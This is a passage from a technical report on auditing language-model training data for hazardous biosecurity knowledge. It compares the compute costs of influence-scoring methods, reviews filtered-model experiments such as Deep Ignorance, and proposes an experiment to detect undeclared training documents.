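All these costs rise quickly with scale. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, one scoring pass would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1,200 times as many as in the example above. With the same compression and passage length, the index would fill roughly 9,000 terabytes.

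### Cheaper scores and what they give up

*LoRIF* (2026) reduces storage further. After random projection, each layer's gradient is a small table of numbers, perhaps 32 by 32. Multiplying a single column by a single row, each with 32 numbers, can often reproduce most of the table. *LoRIF* stores only the column and row, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

In its tests, *LoRIF* matched or nearly matched an earlier method, LoGRA, with about 8 to 9 times less storage, and it answered queries up to 5.6 times faster. The experiments included Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights. A saving of this size would shrink an 87-terabyte index to about 10 terabytes. But the approximation keeps only the strongest pattern in each layer's gradient, so it might miss one hazardous paragraph in a long report about something else.

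Reddy and colleagues used a simplified version of this method in their work on insecure code. They scored only the last four blocks, so the forward pass runs through the whole model but the backward pass can stop after those four. They report a 91.53% speedup over the version that used every block, and they processed all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, 365 million passages would take about 16 days, although the real time would depend on model size and passage length.

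Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing how well the scores predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. Using two blocks gave noticeably worse predictions, and using six or eight gave hardly better ones. A biosecurity auditor couldn't assume that four blocks would also be enough for virology facts. The researchers needed only a ranking, but an auditor couldn't use these scores to compute the unexplained loss reduction, because changes in the other blocks also affect the loss.

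GRASP avoids the backward pass. It uses the model's internal state just before the final layer and the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct tokens. Both are available after a forward pass, and together they determine the final layer's gradient. Min and colleagues report that preparing GRASP's scores for their 10-billion-token pool took 0.27 days, compared with 2.2 days each for TracIn and TRAK.

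Part of this eightfold saving comes from using fewer checkpoints. GRASP used one, while TracIn and TRAK used five. GRASP also summarizes each training sequence using at most its last 32 tokens. If a dangerous protocol appears in the middle of a 2,048-token sequence, the summary may contain little sign of it. This may matter more for finding one hazardous document than for predicting the effect of large subsets, which was GRASP's original purpose.

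A keyword search takes less computation than any of these because it doesn't run the model. An auditor could use one to choose a few million passages for gradient scoring, but would then miss influential documents that share no keywords with the queries.

### Following a document's effect to the end of training

SOURCE and MAGIC estimate how a document affected the finished model, which usually takes more computing resources. Liu and colleagues compared running times on three models, each trained for 16 steps on 512 sequences of 128 tokens. They scored those sequences for 64 queries on one B200 GPU, with 1 terabyte of disk space. The table also includes the formula that follows AdamW's updates through the rest of training.

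| Method | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 34 seconds | 289 seconds | 368 seconds |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 17 seconds | 447 seconds | 3,444 seconds |
| AdamW formula, sampled gradient entries | 28 seconds | 103 seconds | 170 seconds |
| AdamW formula, full gradients | 1,137 seconds | Too little GPU memory | Too little GPU memory |
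| SOURCE | 846 seconds | 28,026 seconds | Too little disk space |
| MAGIC | 1,265 seconds | Too little GPU memory | Too little GPU memory |

Although the training set had only 65,536 tokens, SOURCE took nearly eight hours on the 1.5-billion-weight model. The sampled AdamW formula looks more practical. It keeps ten random sets of 8,192 gradient entries per layer, which made it about 40 times faster than the full version on GPT-2 but moderately less accurate. It also needs the optimizer's state at every step, which ordinary checkpoints don't provide.

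Running time and memory use also depend on the software. The EK-FAC times in the table come from dattri-LLM. With Bergson, a library by Quirke and colleagues, the same method took 171 seconds on GPT-2 and 4,560 seconds on Qwen2.5, and it ran out of GPU memory on OLMo 3. The choice of method also affects the hardware an auditor needs. In Quirke and colleagues' own tests on one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson could compute plain gradient dot products for a model with 72 billion weights, but could run EK-FAC only for one with 14 billion.

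MAGIC has a further problem with long training runs, because it needs the model's state at every step. For a run of N steps, Bergson offers two ways to recover these states:

- The original method keeps a number of states proportional to log N and recomputes the rest, so the total work grows in proportion to N log N.
- A newer method keeps a number proportional to √N, and the work grows only in proportion to N.

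For a run of N = 18,000 steps, log₂ N is about 14 and √N is about 134. Ignoring constant factors, the original method would store about 1.3 terabytes for an 8-billion-weight model, and the newer one about 13 terabytes. Saving every state would take more than 1,700 terabytes. The newer method is probably better for most auditors because disk space is cheaper than repeating the computation many times.

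### Three audits for the same price

Suppose an auditor has a tenth of the computing budget used to train Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model. That is about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, enough to compute gradients for 32 billion tokens. The training run has 20 equal segments, and a typical scientific paper has 10,000 tokens.

| Audit | What the budget buys | What the auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
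| Scoring the declared corpus | A fifth of the corpus at one checkpoint, or every document in two segments | Which of those declared documents probably lowered the loss on the hazardous queries |
| Scoring candidate documents | 160,000 papers at 20 checkpoints | Which candidates could have taught the model the knowledge |
| Retraining sampled segments | Two segments, once each | Whether the declared documents reproduce the developer's checkpoints |

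Scoring every document in a segment takes about as much compute as retraining the segment, since both require a forward and backward pass over the same text. Retraining is the better way to test whether the declared documents account for a fall in loss, because it avoids the gradient approximations. Full scoring makes sense when the auditor wants to know which declared documents were responsible, for example because the filter may have missed some.

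The budget allows retraining only two segments of the run. If one segment was altered, two chosen at random have a 10% chance of including it. Rerunning one segment twice to measure hardware noise would use the whole budget.

Estimating the unexplained loss reduction from a sample takes much less compute. A random sample of 250,000 passages has about 110 million tokens, and using one this size in each of the 20 segments would take about 0.7% of the training run's compute. If a keyword list flags 8% of the corpus as biology, scoring all of that text in the segments that used it takes about another 8%. The whole calculation then fits within the budget and covers every segment.

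The harmless calibration questions could increase the computation required. If the auditor scores every relevant document for the virology questions but only a sample for the geology questions, the two sets of gaps will have different sampling errors. A fair comparison requires scoring every relevant geology document too.

Candidate scoring takes by far the least compute of any audit at the scale most auditors would need. Scoring 2,000 papers at 20 checkpoints takes about 0.1% of the compute used for the training run. The strictest correction for multiple testing requires about 40,000 comparison texts for 2,000 candidates, which would raise the total to 2.6% if the texts are as long as the papers. A test that uses only the documents' losses would take a third as much compute because it needs no backward pass.

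Choi and colleagues' estimate for their own checks is even lower. Their memorization tests and checks on the starting weights and data order would add 1.3% to training compute when the auditor samples 1% of each segment. This assumes that a forward pass takes a third as much compute as a training step, and it excludes retraining. The figure is too low for an audit aimed at undeclared documents, which needs retraining because the memorization test misses added data. Rerunning one of their 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

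They reject rerunning all of training as a routine check, because a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Even a single segment may be too expensive to rerun if the developer used rare or proprietary hardware. In that case, they suggest that the developer rerun the segment on its own machines and save checkpoints closer together. The auditor could then choose one of the shorter stretches to check, and repeat the request if that stretch is still too expensive. With ten new checkpoints in one of the 18 segments, rerunning a stretch would take the auditor about 0.6% of the computation used in the original training run, while the developer would have to rerun the full segment.

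## Tests on biosecurity knowledge in filtered models

Nobody appears to have run a complete audit of this kind on biosecurity knowledge, but researchers have done two parts of one. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models on data with and without text related to biological threats. Quirke and colleagues then taught one of the filtered models some of the missing material and traced its new knowledge to individual tokens.

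### Models with and without the removed text

O'Brien and colleagues' Deep Ignorance models each have 6.9 billion weights. The team trained them on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion tokens in an "annealing" stage. Half of the annealing data was more web text, and most of the rest was scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. They trained one model on all of this data and the others on filtered versions of it.

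The keyword filter removes any document that contains at least two of 6,178 listed biology terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The team used 198,184 labelled examples for the classifier in the two-stage version, which removed a flagged document if any passage in it had more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Biosecurity, multiple choice | Biosecurity, choices hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
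|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Two-stage | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

Guessing gives 25% on both biosecurity tests, which use the 868 and 1,076 WMDP-Bio questions described earlier. With about 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by one or two points, so all the filtered models did about as well as guessing when the choices were hidden. On multiple choice, they still scored 9 to 12 points above guessing.

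Test-taking tricks might explain part of that remainder. The models may also have learned from documents the filter missed, or inferred some answers from permitted biology. Lack of practice with the multiple-choice format doesn't seem to explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned one of each on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, both scores rose by about two points.

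These models suit an audit experiment because the researchers know what they removed, and most of the released models include intermediate checkpoints. The unfiltered model could represent a dishonest developer who declares only the filtered corpus. An auditor would receive that corpus and the model's checkpoints, and the researchers could compare the auditor's findings with what they had removed. The filtered models could serve as the honest case, since any unexplained loss reduction in them would have to come from errors in the method.

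The test would be too easy, though, because a dishonest developer might hide only a few hundred papers. The keyword filter removed about 34 million pretraining documents, and even the weakest filter in the collection removed nearly 4 million. The training runs also differ in more than the removed text, because the team repeated some of the remaining data to keep the token count equal.

The removed documents are also not a reliable list of sources, because the filters flag harmless documents too. On labelled test documents that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even the two-stage filter removed an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real training data, and as a precaution they did not release the removed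 documents.

### Tracing biosecurity knowledge to tokens

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the model whose training data had been keyword-filtered in both stages. They used 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the WMDP forget set, a collection of biology papers that researchers use to test ways of removing hazardous knowledge. The other 15% came from the annealing data. They left the original weights unchanged and trained small added layers called LoRA adapters. The run took about 1,000 steps, each with 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

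MAGIC scored how much each token affected the model's performance on the multiple-choice biosecurity questions by computing a derivative through every training step. Retraining the model without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised its loss on these questions by 0.062, about 21 times the 0.003 increase from retraining without a random 10%.

This is good evidence that the scores identified text that affected the model's answers. Most of the random tokens also came from the biology papers, so the scores did more than separate biology from other subjects. The effect was modest, however, since a rise of 0.062 in the loss multiplies the typical probability of the correct answer by about 0.94. Quirke and colleagues don't report how far fine-tuning lowered the loss in total, so it is unclear how much of the new knowledge came from the removed tokens.

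Some of the high-scoring tokens may have taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions, since the annealing data contains examples in that format. It would help to repeat the test with the choices hidden, and to compare MAGIC with a simple content classifier. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) makes a similar comparison for harmful advice, between influence scores and WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, with 12 retraining runs for each filtering experiment. It also reports that scores based on half of the evaluation questions worked about as well as those based on all of them.

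An auditor would have a much harder task than Quirke and colleagues, who had every training document, ran the training themselves and used exact differentiation instead of TracIn. They hid no documents, so their experiment could not show whether an auditor would notice a missing one. Their library also lacks the multi-checkpoint version of TracIn. They did not release the experiment's final products, which makes it harder for others to test TracIn on the same model.

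MAGIC's success in a short fine-tuning run may not carry over to pretraining. In *MathaMAGICal*, researchers trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. They tried to follow the data's effects through all 30,518 training steps of a model with 86 million weights, but the numbers grew so large that 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting this growth gave usable scores, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which could have been chance.

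The same method worked well over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million weights, its LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 over four stretches of 100 steps. A gradient dot product at a single checkpoint, the closest method to TracIn in these tests, had an LDS near zero.

Rankings of individual blocks of text also did not carry over to runs with different random seeds, but patterns across types of document did. An auditor may therefore find it easier to show that virology papers as a group influenced the model than to identify one paper that did.

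### Influential text that filters pass

A developer can filter its data honestly and still train on text that teaches some of the hazardous knowledge. One reason, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, is that a filter's classifier learns to recognise text about a subject, while the developer wants to remove text that improves the model's abilities in that subject. Some of that text may not look relevant, so the classifier will miss it.

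Short passages can also teach a model more than their length suggests. According to the paper, GPT-2's developers found that it had picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a little French. A filter that judges whole documents would probably have classified most of these documents as English.

The researchers tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous biology. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, removing either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens from the training data. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. After token filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth. Medical passages in otherwise permitted documents probably account for much of this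 difference.

The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. This suggests that it learned little of what the exams tested from text on unrelated subjects, and the researchers conclude that filtering by subject generally works well. For an auditor, a stray paragraph about virology is therefore a more likely source of hazardous knowledge than a document that seems unrelated.

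It is hard to say how much text a filter must miss for a model to learn hazardous knowledge from it. *DETER* (2026) reports that a filtered model with about 1 billion weights matched an unfiltered one's loss on medical text after training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, or about ten papers at 10,000 tokens each. But a model can lower its loss on medical text by learning the style without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models learned biosecurity knowledge much more slowly, and were still resistant to learning it after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

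Even a perfect filter wouldn't guarantee that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering makes the trained weights statistically independent of the excluded sample, but the permitted data can still help the model with the harmful task.

If the model learned from permitted text, the declared documents should account for the fall in loss, and the auditor could score their tokens to look for the passages responsible. The auditor could also measure how much hazardous biology the filter missed by having a larger model judge a random sample of the declared corpus. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers did this with text that had passed a screen for references to certain animals.

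### The missing experiment

To find out whether TracIn can expose undeclared documents, researchers would need to hide some from an auditor and count how often the auditor noticed. They could use harmless medical papers in place of dangerous ones. Starting from one checkpoint of a model that had never trained on such papers, they could train many copies for a single segment, in three ways:

- **Honest:** the developer trains on the declared documents, which contain no medical papers.
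- **Honest with a faulty filter:** the declared documents include some medical papers that the filter missed.
- **Dishonest:** the developer secretly replaces some declared documents with medical papers of the same total length.

The second group matters because an auditor must be able to tell a filter's mistakes from concealment. In the dishonest runs, keeping the training length constant would ensure that the auditor couldn't detect the change merely from the model having trained on more text.

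The auditor would receive the checkpoints, optimizer state, learning rates, declared documents in order, and a set of medical questions, but would not be told the type of run. The auditor would first decide whether the declared documents account for what the model learned. The researchers would then provide a pool of candidate documents and ask which the developer had used. If the researchers had chosen the hidden papers at random from this pool, the unused papers would be a fair comparison set.

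They would repeat the dishonest runs with smaller and smaller hidden sets. For a segment of 490 million tokens, as in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, the sizes could be:

| Hidden papers | Tokens | Share of the segment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 million | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 2% |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.2% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.02% |

Choi and colleagues detected additions as small as about 3% by retraining a segment, so only the first row is within the range they tested.

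The detection rates would mean little without a fixed false-positive rate. The researchers could choose a threshold using one group of honest runs and check it on a second group. If the auditor raised no false alarms in 300 honest runs, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate was at most 1%. Both groups should include runs with a faulty filter.

The experiment would need 800 runs, with 100 for choosing the threshold, 300 for checking it and 100 for each of the four sizes of hidden set. Each run would use 490 million tokens, for a total of 392 billion, about 70% of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one model. With a model of the same size on similar hardware, the runs would take about 11,000 GPU-hours. Retraining each segment as part of the audit would double that.

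A smaller model would be cheaper, but it might not learn enough to answer the questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found models below 1.8 billion parameters too weak for the medical exams, so it measured their loss on medical text instead.

Suppose TracIn detected 1,000 hidden papers in 90 of 100 runs, but detected 100 hidden papers in only three of 100. It would usually find a large undeclared collection but almost always miss a small one. The researchers should run segment retraining, a loss-based membership test and a keyword search on the same models to see whether influence scores add anything. They would also need some longer runs, because later training may erase the evidence.

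### Studies that come close

No 2026 study appears to combine all these elements. Banaei and colleagues' OLMo 2 experiment comes closest on membership, but they tested documents they already had and used losses instead of influence scores.

*STRIDE* (2026) tested whether influence scores could trace mathematics problems to copies of them in the training data. The copies were added to web text at known rates, and a model with 500 million weights was fine-tuned on the mixture. A gradient method found 62% of the copies, and combining it with a method based on the model's activations found 74%, compared with about 1% for random choice. However, the collection searched contained the copies, whereas an auditor would have only the declared part of the training data.

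*idSCD* (2026) tests whether a model's weights and activations reveal which datasets it was trained on. The researchers used 27 combinations of training data for tasks such as recognising emotions and classifying medical text, including mixtures that left out one dataset at a time. Leaving out a dataset is close to the comparison an auditor needs, but the auditor would be looking for a few papers, which contain much less text than a whole dataset.

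Research on image models offers a better example of how to report results. In *SpectralCanary* (2026), researchers fine-tuned image generators with and without protected pictures and compared them at successive checkpoints. After five passes over the data, their test identified 73% of the images from the model trained on protected pictures, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the test relied on a pattern they had planted in those pictures beforehand, much like a canary.

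*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* could help identify the undeclared documents. Its method limits the expected share of flagged documents that were not in the training data, even when the evidence for different documents is related, as it would be for a set of virology papers.
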